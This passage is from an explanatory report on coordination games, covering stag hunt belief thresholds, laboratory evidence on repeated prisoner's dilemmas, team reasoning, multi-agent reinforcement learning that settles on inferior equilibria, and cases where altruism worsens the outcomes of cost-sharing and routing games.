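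Two players who cooperate until betrayed each get 3 per round, for an average total of 6. Two who always defect each get 1 per round, for an average total of 2. If a player who cooperates until betrayed meets one who always defects, the defector gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5. The other player gets 0 and then 1 per round, for an average total of 1.

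| | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until betrayed** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

These totals make the game a generalised stag hunt, with R = 6, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 1. The belief threshold is (2 − 1)/(6 + 2 − 5 − 1) = 0.5. When this dilemma is repeated with continuation probability δ, the threshold for a selfish player is (1 − δ)/(2δ). If δ is below 1/3, this threshold exceeds 1, so defecting is better whatever the player believes.

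A prosocial weight of 0.1 is too small to change behaviour in a single round, where the threshold weight is 0.25. In the repeated game, it changes the 5 in the table to 4.6 and the 1 to 1.4, which lowers the belief threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. If the players' beliefs are uniformly distributed, the chance that both start above the belief threshold rises from 25 to 49 per cent.

| Continuation probability | Belief threshold, α = 0 | Belief threshold, α = 0.1 |
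|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none: defecting is always better | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

A larger weight isn't always better in a repeated game. Cooperating until betrayed works because the player defects after a betrayal. An agent with a weight above 1/4 prefers to cooperate even with a defector, so it has no reason to punish, and a selfish partner who discovers this can collect 4 in every round. An agent with a weight of 0.1 still prefers to defect once its partner has.

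*The Stag Hunt* contains a table of the same kind for a dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1 and a continuation probability of 0.6. Skyrms uses it to examine Hobbes's reply to the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break agreements. Hobbes argued that nobody will cooperate with the Foole afterwards. Skyrms observes that this persuades the Foole only if he believes that the people he deals with aren't fools, and that someone who wants to play safe will still always defect. The belief threshold in his table is 2/3. With these payoffs, cooperation becomes risk dominant only when the continuation probability exceeds 2/3. Willis and colleagues make a similar, more general point that strategies which depend on past play add cooperative equilibria but don't remove the bad ones.

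Economists had long used a simpler test, checking only whether cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game. It is one if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), a threshold that doesn't depend on S. In *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, Blonski and Spagnolo (2015) instead measure how risky cooperation is by comparing a cooperative equilibrium with the only safe equilibrium, in which everyone always defects. In an earlier paper of the same title, they found that every cooperative equilibrium is risk dominated for a significant range of payoffs and continuation probabilities. If S in the running dilemma fell from 0 to −3, the minimum continuation probability would still be 1/3, but the belief threshold at δ = 0.5 would rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

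### What people do in repeated dilemmas

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested whether people learn to cooperate when the theory allows it. They had 266 New York University undergraduates each play between 23 and 77 repeated dilemmas, with partners chosen at random for each game. T was 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12. The researchers varied R and the continuation probability between sessions. The last two columns show how often people cooperated in the first round of a game.

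| Continuation probability | R | Belief threshold | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 32 | none | 34% | 10% |

Cooperation was only weakly related to the threshold in the first game, but over all games it followed the threshold closely, with one pair of treatments out of order. Cooperation is an equilibrium in every treatment except the last, so the equilibrium test can't explain why cooperation ranged from 19 to 85 per cent in the other five.

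The pattern also holds in the larger dataset of Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), whose *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* pooled 32 treatments from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants. By the fifteenth game, 63 per cent of people started by cooperating where cooperation was risk dominant, compared with 20 per cent where it wasn't. Among the risk-dominant treatments, a threshold 0.1 lower went with about 11 percentage points more cooperation. Above 0.5, the threshold's value made no clear difference, and people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot dilemmas. Almost three quarters of the participants came from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette had co-written, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

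S also affects behaviour. Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels report in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a criterion that accounts for S predicts behaviour well. In one treatment, the continuation probability was 0.75, above the 0.5 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium. But the loss from cooperating alone was eight times the gain from cooperating together, which put the belief threshold at 0.8, and very few people cooperated.

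People also seem to learn roughly as the belief model assumes. In the pooled data, people whose last partner had started by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to start the next game by cooperating, although they usually had a different partner.

A low threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation, however. In two treatments with thresholds of about 0.29 and 0.35, only about a third of people were cooperating by the seventh game. Dal Bó and Fréchette found this surprising because people in one-shot coordination games usually settle on an equilibrium that is both payoff dominant and risk dominant.

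### Does concern for others matter when the game repeats?

Dreber and colleagues found that generous people mostly did not cooperate more in repeated dilemmas, although we would expect them to if a small prosocial weight lowers the threshold as much as the arithmetic suggests. Their 278 participants played with a continuation probability of 7/8. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment, and the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Afterwards, each participant divided some money between themselves and a stranger.

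Participants who gave more to the stranger also cooperated more when the gift was 3 units, the one treatment in which always defecting was the only equilibrium. In the other three treatments, giving didn't predict cooperation. When the researchers asked about motives, a large majority said that earning the most in the long run mattered more than helping their partner or doing the right thing.

This counts against the idea that altruism drives cooperation in repeated games, but it isn't a strong test of whether altruism can lead people to cooperate when they otherwise wouldn't. Without the random errors, the selfish belief thresholds in the three cooperative treatments would be between 0.05 and 0.14, so hardly anyone would need concern for others to prefer cooperating. The errors raise those thresholds, and in the first treatment they raise it enough to remove the cooperative equilibrium.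 Still, a better test would use a game with a selfish threshold near 0.5, where an altruism weight of 0.1 should change many more people's choices.

Inequity aversion did no better. With λ = 2 and β = 0.6, the highest-utility strategy in the cooperative treatments starts by defecting, and very few people used it. Many instead used lenient strategies, which forgive the first defection or two. These earned a lot of money but give low utility in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

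### Which strategies to compare

Players can condition their choices on past moves in infinitely many ways, and the repeated dilemma is a stag hunt only for some pairs of these strategies. The table uses the running dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.5. Suspicious tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, as tit-for-tat does, but starts by defecting.

| First strategy | Second strategy | Both use the first | Second against first | First against second | Both use the second | Resulting game |
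|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | prisoner's dilemma |
| Cooperate until betrayed | Always defect | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | stag hunt |
| Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat | 6 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2 | first strategy always better |

The last row has no coordination problem. Even a player who is sure that the partner will start by defecting does better with tit-for-tat, because cooperating in the first round makes the partner cooperate in the next. Whether a cautious player should defect therefore depends on what kind of defector the player is worried about.

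Dal Bó and Fréchette defend the comparison with always defecting on two grounds. First, any cooperative strategy that responds to a constant defector as Grim does, including tit-for-tat, gives the same threshold. Second, always defecting, Grim and tit-for-tat together account for most of the play in 15 of the 17 treatments for which they report estimates, while suspicious tit-for-tat is usually rare. The stag hunt is therefore a reasonable description of what the participants faced, although it doesn't follow from the rules of the game.

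The threshold's success also doesn't prove that people reason by comparing these strategies. In *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, Breitmoser (2013) derives the critical continuation probability of Blonski and colleagues from a different equilibrium, in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and randomise after anything else. He argues that people play this way. Dal Bó and Fréchette disagree. They find that once people had played at least four games, five strategies without any randomising account for every choice in 84 per cent of the games that lasted more than one round.

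Theorists who allow more strategies disagree about which behaviour should win. Volij found that always defecting is the only strategy to survive in the long run when simple machines play the game and occasionally change strategy at random. Dal Bó and Pujals (2020), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, study patient players who sometimes make mistakes. They find a class of strategies that keep a large basin of attraction against any finite set of other strategies. The class excludes unforgiving strategies such as Grim, and its symmetric strategies cooperate.

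Mistakes also matter in the laboratory. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues report in *It's Payback Time* that an earlier experiment with random errors found no support for the idea that cooperation depends on whether tit-for-tat is risk dominant. They reanalyse its data using Payback, a similar strategy that, unlike tit-for-tat, can be sustained in equilibrium.

The threshold can be informative even when cooperation is not an equilibrium. If players know which round is the last, selfish players should defect in that round, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the start. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) nevertheless find that, in such games, the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting accounts for an important part of how the game's parameters affect people's initial cooperation.

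## Why agents with identical goals can still fail to coordinate

When agents put enough weight on others (α = 1/2 for a pair), they all have the same goal of maximizing total welfare. This removes every incentive conflict, but the agents can still fail to coordinate.

When every agent cares only about welfare, an outcome with the highest welfare the game allows is an equilibrium, because no agent can raise welfare by changing its choice alone. The price of stability is therefore 1.

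This argument doesn't rule out other equilibria. When everyone maximises welfare, an outcome is an equilibrium if no agent can raise welfare by changing its choice alone, even if two agents could raise it by changing together. So foraging together remains an equilibrium in the running stag hunt example even at α = 1/2.

A central planner who chose for both players would pick hunting. Researchers often treat a common-payoff game, in which all agents receive the same reward, as a single decision problem over everyone's actions. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out that this is correct for a planner but not for agents that learn independently, because it leaves out how each agent settles on its own action.

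### The Hi-Lo game and Regan's two agents

In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. The two colleagues who had to agree on a program were playing this game.

A prosocial reward has no effect here, because both players get the same payoff in every cell. At every α, the belief threshold is 1/3. With the same learning model and uniform starting beliefs as for the stag hunt, a pair ends up at High about 83 per cent of the time and at Low about 17 per cent, also at every α.

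Most people find High obvious, but it is hard to derive. Each player should choose High if the other is likely to, and the same is true of Low, so knowing that both players are rational and want the same thing isn't enough to show that they should choose High.

The legal scholar and philosopher Donald Regan found the same difficulty in act-utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whatever has the best consequences overall. In his example, two agents called Whiff and Poof can each push a button. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither pushes, and 0 if only one pushes. If neither pushes, each has done the best act available given what the other did, since pushing alone would have produced 0. But the outcome is worth 4 less than if both had pushed.

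In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) concludes that a group can achieve its best outcome only if every member satisfies act-utilitarianism, but that the group may fall short even when every member does. By "satisfies", Regan means that the agents actually do what the theory requires, so mistakes and false beliefs don't explain the failure. In game-theoretic terms, the best outcome is an equilibrium but may not be the only one.

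The two agents could instead follow the rule of doing their part in the best plan for everyone. If both follow it, they get 10. But if Poof is not going to push, the rule still requires Whiff to push, and the outcome is worth 0 instead of the 6 they would get if neither pushed. Regan wants an adaptable theory, meaning that whichever agents follow it produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proposes that each agent first identify who else is willing and able to co-operate, then do its part in the best plan for that group.

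| Rule | Both follow it | Only Whiff follows it and Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Do the best act given what the other does | 10 or 6 | 6 |
| Do your part in the best plan for both | 10 | 0 |
| Find the co-operators, then do your part in their best plan | 10 | 6 |

Regan also argues that no theory of the form "an agent should do that act which..." can be adaptable. An adaptable theory must also require agents to reach their choices in a certain way. This matters for prosocial rewards because a reward only ranks actions by their results and does not make an agent find out who else will co-operate.

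Critics may object that Regan's rule is circular, since Whiff can identify Poof as a co-operator only if Poof has identified Whiff as one. Regan discusses a similar objection that Jonathan Harrison made to an earlier proposal, and spends two chapters arguing that the idea is consistent. But he says his main concern is theory, and he writes relatively little about how agents would recognise each other in practice.

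### Team reasoning

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold argue that players in Hi-Lo should ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Their account, called team reasoning, goes roughly as follows:

1. We are the members of a group.
2. Each of us identifies with the group, and we all know this.
3. Each of us wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible, and we all know this too.
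4. We all know that exactly one combination of choices gives the group its highest payoff.
5. Therefore, each of us should do our part in that combination.

In Hi-Lo, this leads both players to choose High. A shared reward supplies only the goal in premise 3. It doesn't make agents identify with a group or reason from its point of view. Premise 4 also fails whenever two combinations are tied for best.

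Team reasoning changes how agents reason but leaves their goals unchanged. This isn't a flaw in the theory, but it means the theory can't support the claim that caring about others is enough for coordination. Two agents that value only the group's payoff can still end up at Low if each chooses the best response to what it expects the other to do.

Team reasoners also need to be confident enough that their partners reason the same way. Bacharach allows for members who don't. Suppose each player reasons as a team member with probability w and otherwise chooses Low. If the team's plan is High, the average payoff is 2w² + (1 − w)². If the plan is Low, both players choose Low and get 1. High is therefore the better plan only if w exceeds 2/3.

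Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our "Best"?*, argues that agents who frame their options collectively can make better outcomes available than strict act-utilitarians can. He defends a dualist view in which both individual reasons and "team-reasons" are fundamental. He keeps individual reasoning because an agent still needs it when others won't do their part.

### Equally good outcomes and different standards

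In Battle of the Sexes, a prosocial reward can end the players' disagreement over where to meet without determining which event they choose. With the earlier payoffs (3 for meeting at one's own favourite event, 2 for meeting at the other's, 0 for being apart), a selfish player who thinks the other is equally likely to go to either event expects 1.5 from their own favourite and 1 from the other's. Two such players each go to their own favourite and get nothing. At α = 1/2, each player values meeting at either event at 2.5, so both events have an expected value of 1.25 and neither player has a reason to prefer one.

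Identical reasoning doesn't help two players meet if they can describe the events only as "mine" and "yours". If each goes to their own favourite, they miss each other, and the same happens if each goes to the other's favourite. They need something that distinguishes between the players or singles out one event, such as a convention, a message or a shared history.

Agents that learn together can develop a shared history that helps them coordinate. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, trained pairs of agents on a game with two ways to match, each worth 10, and a payoff of 0 for a mismatch. The pairs coordinated quickly, settling on each way of matching in about half of the trials. But two agents taken from different pairs would then match only about half the time.

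Agents can also care about everyone and still have different goals, because there is more than one way to define the group's good. Stastny et al. (2021) call this problem "normative disagreement". Suppose the opera gives Ann 5 and Bob 1, the boxing match gives each of them 2, and they get nothing if they go to different places. Bob wants the highest total, so he prefers the opera, where the total is 6 instead of 4. Ann wants the worse-off person to do as well as possible, so she prefers the boxing match. If each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either event, Bob goes to the opera and Ann to the boxing match. Each has chosen the event that gives them less, and both get nothing.

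The shared-goal result therefore requires that the agents use the same standard, as well as caring about each other.

### Learners that share every reward

Claus and Boutilier studied agents that receive exactly the same reward but don't know the payoff table. Each agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action and moves that estimate part of the way towards each new reward the action brings. The agent usually takes an action with a high estimate but sometimes explores by trying another, and it explores less as training goes on.

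In their climbing game, each of two agents has three actions. The table gives the reward that both receive.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both agents do best when they both play 1, and both playing 2 is also an equilibrium. At first, the agents choose almost at random. Against a random partner, A averages −6.3 with action 1, −7.7 with action 2, and 3.7 with action 3. B averages −6.3, −5.7, and 1.7 for the same actions. Both therefore learn to play 3, which gives them 5.

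This is not an equilibrium, so the agents change their actions. While A plays 3, B discovers that action 2 earns 6. Once B plays 2 regularly, A discovers that action 2 earns 7. Both then keep playing 2, because an agent that tries action 1 alone receives −30. They end up with 7 out of a possible 11, although their interests never conflicted.

Averaging favours the safe action because an agent's estimate combines rewards from when its partner matched it with rewards from when its partner was trying something else. Action 1 earns a high reward when the partner matches it and a very low one when the partner is exploring, and early in training every partner is exploring. The estimate is correct for the partner the agent had, but it is a poor guide to what the pair could achieve. A prosocial reward can't help, since both agents already receive the same reward.

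Claus and Boutilier's penalty game shows how the size of the penalty matters.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **A plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A plays 3** | k | 0 | 10 |

The penalty k is zero or negative. Against a random partner, action 2 averages 0.67 and the other two actions average (10 + k)/3, so action 2 looks best if k is below −8. At k = −100, the other two actions average −30, and Claus and Boutilier consider it virtually certain that the agents will converge to the outcome worth 2. Over 100 trials for each setting, pairs became less likely to reach either of the best outcomes as the penalty grew.

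Claus and Boutilier also trained agents that see each other's actions and learn the value of every combination, but the extra information didn't help much. After learning, such an agent can tell that the pair is stuck at an inferior outcome, but it stays there because it still chooses the action with the highest average value given how its partner has behaved so far. They prove that, if exploration decreases in the right way, both types of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

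### Learning rules that favour the best outcome

Since the agents already share a goal, one remedy is to change how they learn. Claus and Boutilier tried judging an action partly by its best possible result, as if the partner would match it. On its own, this optimism did badly in the penalty game at k = −10, because the game has two best outcomes and optimism gives the agents no way to choose between them. When the agents also considered how likely the partner was to match, they reached a best outcome every time. A rule that weighted an action's best value and its average value equally did the same, with fewer losses along the way. Claus and Boutilier describe these experiments as preliminary.

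Lenient learning applies similar optimism to agents that see only their own rewards. A lenient agent ignores many of the low rewards it receives early in training, on the assumption that its partner was still exploring. One way to do this is to update on the best of several rewards. In the climbing game against a random partner, the best of three tries is enough to reverse the ranking:

| Action | A's average reward | A's average best of three | B's average reward | B's average best of three |
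|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.3 | 6.6 | −6.3 | 6.6 |
| 2 | −7.7 | 3.8 | −5.7 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

However, a lenient agent can mistake luck for coordination. An action that yields 12 or −12 on a coin toss, whatever the partner does, averages 0, but the best of three tries averages 9, more than for any action in the table. Lenient agents therefore become less lenient as training goes on.

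Pareto Actor-Critic (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) is a policy gradient method in which each agent updates its policy as if the others will choose the actions that are best for it. This optimism is reasonable in games where all agents agree on which outcome is best, including the stag hunt. It would be dangerous in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent's best outcome comes from exploiting its partner.

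A more recent approach takes the partner's learning into account. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, start from Meta-MAPG, an algorithm that adds two corrections to the ordinary policy gradient. One accounts for how the agent's current policy affects its own later learning, and the other for how it affects its partner's. The corrections change only the policy update, so the agents remain selfish.

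In a one-shot stag hunt, a policy is a probability of hunting, so the researchers could test a grid of 441 pairs of starting policies. Ordinary policy gradient led to mutual hunting from 27.0 per cent of the pairs, and Meta-MAPG from 42.6 per cent. The gains came from pairs near the boundary between the two basins of attraction, and every pair that led to mutual hunting under ordinary policy gradient still did under Meta-MAPG. Increasing Meta-MAPG's correction raised the share further, to 62.8 per cent at the strongest setting.

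They then removed each correction in turn, training 100 pairs with each version.

| Corrections used | Stag hunt: pairs that cooperate | Repeated prisoner's dilemma: pairs that cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 8% |
| Own learning only | 27% | 8% |
| Partner's learning only | 42% | 32% |
| Both | 42% | 37% |

The correction for the partner's learning accounts for nearly all of the gain. But it doesn't vanish at an equilibrium, so it moves the point where learning stops. Shcherbinin and colleagues suggest switching it off once the agents are in the right basin. Doing so made no measurable difference in the stag hunt, where 42.5 per cent of 80 pairs cooperated, compared with 41.25 per cent when the correction stayed on.

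The method has not yet worked reliably with neural networks. The researchers trained 25 pairs of agents with each version in a layout of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks must split the work of making and delivering soup. The median score was zero for every version. Agents that corrected only for the partner's learning had the highest mean, 4.77, compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners, but a single pair that scored 117 accounts for 4.68 of that 4.77. In three other simple multi-agent tasks, the versions mostly performed alike, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with neural networks, they all learned to defect.

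Shcherbinin and colleagues leave open which equilibrium a designer should aim for. They note that the highest payoffs, total welfare, fairness and robustness can conflict, the same problem that kept Ann and Bob from coordinating.

### Unreliable partners

Optimistic learners do best when their partners eventually become reliable. If a partner keeps making mistakes or was trained separately, the safe equilibrium has an advantage. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, make agents risk-averse so that they guard against bad surprises from their partners, and measure the drawbacks.

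In one version of the stag hunt, agents collect resources on a 9 × 9 grid before they interact. Mutual hunting gives each agent 4, hunting alone gives 0, and hunting hare gives 2 whatever the partner does. An agent that cares only about average reward should hunt stag if it believes its partner will do so with probability above 0.5. At this threshold, neither equilibrium is risk dominant, so even a little risk aversion favours the hare. Under one standard measure, an agent with risk aversion θ values a gamble at −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θ × reward)], where E denotes the average over the partner's choices. The belief threshold then becomes 1/(1 + e^(−2θ)), which is 0.73 at θ = 0.5 and 0.88 at θ = 1.

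The experimental results match this calculation. The least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag, with a team return near 60, while the most risk-averse pairs settled on hunting hare, with a return near 20. When the researchers made the partner take a fixed action some of the time, the risk-averse agents kept most of their return, but the stag hunters' return dropped sharply.

That comparison makes the cautious agents look better than they are, because it expresses each return as a share of what the same agent earned with a reliable partner. A pair that earns 60 could lose half of it and still do better than a pair that always earns 20. The cautious agents would have earned more only if the stag hunters had lost more than two thirds of their return.

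The evidence from Overcooked is stronger, because pairs with different levels of risk aversion earned similar returns there when partners were reliable. When the partner took a fixed action 30 per cent of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their return, while risk-neutral and less risk-averse agents kept less than 40 per cent. The moderately risk-averse agents also did well with partners that had trained under a different algorithm. An algorithm that computes a Nash equilibrium at every step learned more slowly and did worse. Gonzales and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing different equilibria at different steps, which disrupted the division of labour.

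Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, want agents to keep hunting with an unpredictable partner. They too find that risk aversion about rewards raises the belief threshold, which makes hunting harder to sustain. They instead make the agent learn less from hunts when its partner is unpredictable. They multiply each update after a hunt by 1/(1 + βv), where v = p(1 − p), p is a running estimate of how often the partner hunts, and β sets the strength of the reduction. At β = 1, the multiplier is never below 0.8. Updates after foraging stay the same.

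Ganguly and colleagues claim that shrinking the update after a hunt lowers the belief threshold, but whether it does depends on what the agent has been earning. In policy gradient methods, an agent reinforces an action according to how far the reward exceeds a baseline, usually an average of past rewards. Suppose mutual hunting pays 5, foraging pays 2 and hunting alone pays −5, so the ordinary threshold is 0.7. If the baseline is 2, shrinking the update can't change whether hunting looks better than foraging, so the threshold stays at 0.7. If the pair has been hunting successfully and the baseline is 5, failed hunts discourage hunting less and the threshold falls to about 0.63. If the baseline is 0, the threshold rises to about 0.74. The method should therefore help agents keep cooperating, which is its stated purpose, but could make it harder for them to start. Ganguly and colleagues predict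 a larger drop for this game, to 0.58, but their formula gives about 0.68.

In the experiment, agents using this method hunted more than 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 to 75 per cent for agents trained with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm. The agents' partner did not learn and picked a new random strategy at every step. The results show that the method keeps an agent hunting beside an erratic partner, but not that it helps two learning agents keep each other hunting. According to the paper, prosocial agents stop cooperating when partners are noisy, but its reported experiments compare the method only with its own variants and with agents that have no prosocial reward.

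## Routing and cost sharing: when concern for others raises the worst case

Agents with a shared goal can settle on a bad equilibrium, and their concern for each other can make that equilibrium harder to leave. Such concern can also create a bad equilibrium that selfish agents would not have. Computer scientists have shown this in games where players share the cost of facilities or choose between crowded roads.

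Chen and colleagues model a player with altruism level γ as counting each other player's cost γ times as much as its own, so a player is selfish at γ = 0 and counts everyone equally at γ = 1. In these cost games, the price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium.

### Staying with an old facility

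In a fair cost-sharing game, players choose which facilities to use, and the users of each facility split its cost equally. Suppose n players share an old facility that costs K, so each pays K/n. A new facility costs 1 and could serve them all.

A player who moves alone saves K/n but pays 1 for the new facility. The others still need the old one, so together they pay K/n more. The group saves nothing, and its total cost rises from K to K + 1. A player with altruism level γ subtracts γ × K/n from its own saving of K/n, so it moves only if

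(1 − γ) × K/n > 1.

Everyone staying with the old facility is therefore an equilibrium when K is at most n/(1 − γ). The best outcome costs 1, so the price of anarchy can be as high as n/(1 − γ). With ten selfish players, staying is an equilibrium only if the old facility costs at most 10. That limit rises to 20 at γ = 1/2 and to 100 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1 the price of anarchy is unbounded, because a player moving alone never lowers the total cost.

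Chen and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of a fair cost-sharing game costs more than n/(1 − γ) times the best outcome. In an equilibrium, no player gains by switching to the facilities it would use in the best outcome. Even counting the effect on others, switching costs a player at most the full price of those facilities. Adding these prices over all players counts each facility at most n times, so (1 − γ) times the equilibrium cost is at most n times the best cost.

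Altruism improves the best equilibrium for the same reason that it worsens the worst one. Suppose three people can hire a minibus for 12 and split the price, or travel alone for 11.9, 5.9 and 3.9. If they are selfish, the third leaves the minibus to pay 3.9 instead of 4. The second then leaves to pay 5.9 instead of 6, and the first leaves to pay 11.9 instead of 12. In the only equilibrium, everyone travels alone, at a total cost of 21.7.

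Leaving the minibus saves the third person 0.1 and costs the other two 4 in total, so concern of γ = 0.03 is enough to make that person stay. Sharing the minibus then becomes an equilibrium, and the price of stability falls from 1.81 to 1. Everyone travelling alone remains an equilibrium at every γ, because nobody wants to hire the minibus alone, so the price of anarchy stays at 1.81.

Altruists are reluctant to leave any facility they share with others, good or bad. Chen and colleagues show that the price of stability in fair cost-sharing games is at most (1 − γ)Hₙ + γ, where Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For ten players, this bound falls from 2.93 at γ = 0 to 1.96 at γ = 1/2 and 1 at γ = 1.

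The bound reaches 1 only at full altruism, but a particular game may need less. At γ = 1/2, cutting the second and third fares to 2.9 and 1.9 makes the three travellers abandon the minibus again, but raising γ to 0.525 brings them back to it. Apt and Schäfer measure the concern needed to make a best outcome stable, which they call the selfishness level. They show that when each player uses a single facility, this level is at most half the ratio of the highest facility cost to the lowest, minus 1 (or 0 if this is negative). This limit does not depend on the number of players.

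### Why concern helps in the stag hunt but not here

In the stag hunt, a prosocial reward made agents more willing to risk cooperating. In a two-player cost-sharing game where the old facility costs 1.5 and the new one costs 1, the same reward makes agents less willing to move to the new facility. In the table, costs appear as negative rewards.

| Facilities | Partner moves | Partner stays |
|---|---|---|
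| **Move** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, −1.5 |
| **Stay** | −1.5, −1 | −0.75, −0.75 |

If moving counts as cooperating, then R = −0.5, T = −1.5, P = −0.75 and S = −1. A selfish player moves if it thinks its partner is more than 20 per cent likely to move. With equal weights on both players' rewards, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. Moving alone raises the mover's cost by 0.25 and the partner's by 0.75, so counting the partner's cost makes moving look riskier. In the learning model used for the stag hunt, with uniform starting beliefs, a selfish pair ends up at the new facility about 95 per cent of the time and an equal-weight pair about 73 per cent.

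The numerator of the prosocial belief threshold is P − S − α(T − S), so the sign of T − S decides which way concern works. A mismatch gives the cooperator S and the defector T, and there are three cases:

- If T is larger than S, the lone cooperator ends up worse off than its partner. Counting the partner's reward softens the loss, and the threshold falls as α rises. In the running stag hunt, T − S is 3.
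- If T equals S, both players suffer equally from a mismatch and α has no effect, as in Hi-Lo.
- If T is smaller than S, the partner ends up worse off, and the threshold rises with α. In the facility game, T − S is −0.5.

*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) gives formulas for the threshold of a selfish player and of one who cares only about total welfare. The selfish player's threshold minus the other's is (T − S) / [2(R + P − S − T)]. The sign test is this report's own derivation from those definitions and does not appear in Hill et al. or Chen et al. It applies to symmetric two-player games in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

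The harm is limited because equal weights keep mutual cooperation risk dominant whenever R exceeds P, as they did in the stag hunt. The table shows both thresholds for a new facility costing 1.

| Cost of old facility | Selfish threshold | Equal-weight threshold | Price of anarchy with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 3 | none: always moves | 0.25 | 3 |
| 9 | none: always moves | 0.10 | 9 |

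When the old facility costs 3, a player who moves alone saves 0.5 but raises the partner's cost by 1.5. Selfish players always move, so they have only the good equilibrium. Players who weight their partner's cost equally with their own also have a bad equilibrium, in which both stay.

As the old facility becomes more expensive, the bad equilibrium gets worse but also becomes easier to avoid. The price of anarchy reflects only the first effect, because it is calculated from the worst equilibrium, however few starting points lead there. In larger groups the bad equilibrium is harder to avoid. Suppose ten players who count everyone equally share an old facility that costs 100. Moving lowers the total by 99 or more only if all nine others move, and it raises the total by 1 if none of them does. A player should therefore move only if it thinks each of the others is at least 37 per cent likely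 to move. Agents that start by choosing at random would meet this threshold, but a group that has long used the old facility and expects to keep using it would not.

### Roads that get crowded

A driver who leaves a crowded road makes the trip faster for those who stay. Suppose two drivers can each choose between road A, which takes as many minutes as it has drivers, and road B, which always takes 2 + γ minutes. If both take A, each spends 2 minutes. A driver who moves to B spends γ more minutes and saves the other driver 1 minute, so a driver with altruism level γ is indifferent. Both staying on A is therefore an equilibrium with a total of 4 minutes, while the best total is 3 + γ minutes, with one driver on each road.

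The ratio of the two totals is 4/(3 + γ), which falls from 1.33 when drivers are selfish to 1 when they give others' delays as much weight as their own. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result that this ratio is exactly the price of anarchy for all symmetric single-resource congestion games with linear delays. In these games, every player chooses one resource from the same list, and each resource's delay is a fixed amount plus a multiple of its number of users.

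The improvement applies only to equilibria in which nobody randomises. Suppose ten drivers each choose one of ten identical roads at random. Chen and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium at every altruism level, because no driver can do better while the others choose at random. The total delay averages 19, compared with 10 if each driver took a separate road. The ratio of these totals approaches 2 as the number of drivers and roads grows.

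In general linear congestion games, a route can use several roads, so a driver who switches routes relieves some roads but crowds others. The price of anarchy then rises with altruism. Chen and colleagues give an example with three drivers. Each can take a short route, made up of one main road and one side street, or a detour that uses the other two drivers' main roads and one of their side streets. At γ = 1, the delay on a main road is twice the number of drivers on it, and the delay on a side street equals the number of drivers on it.

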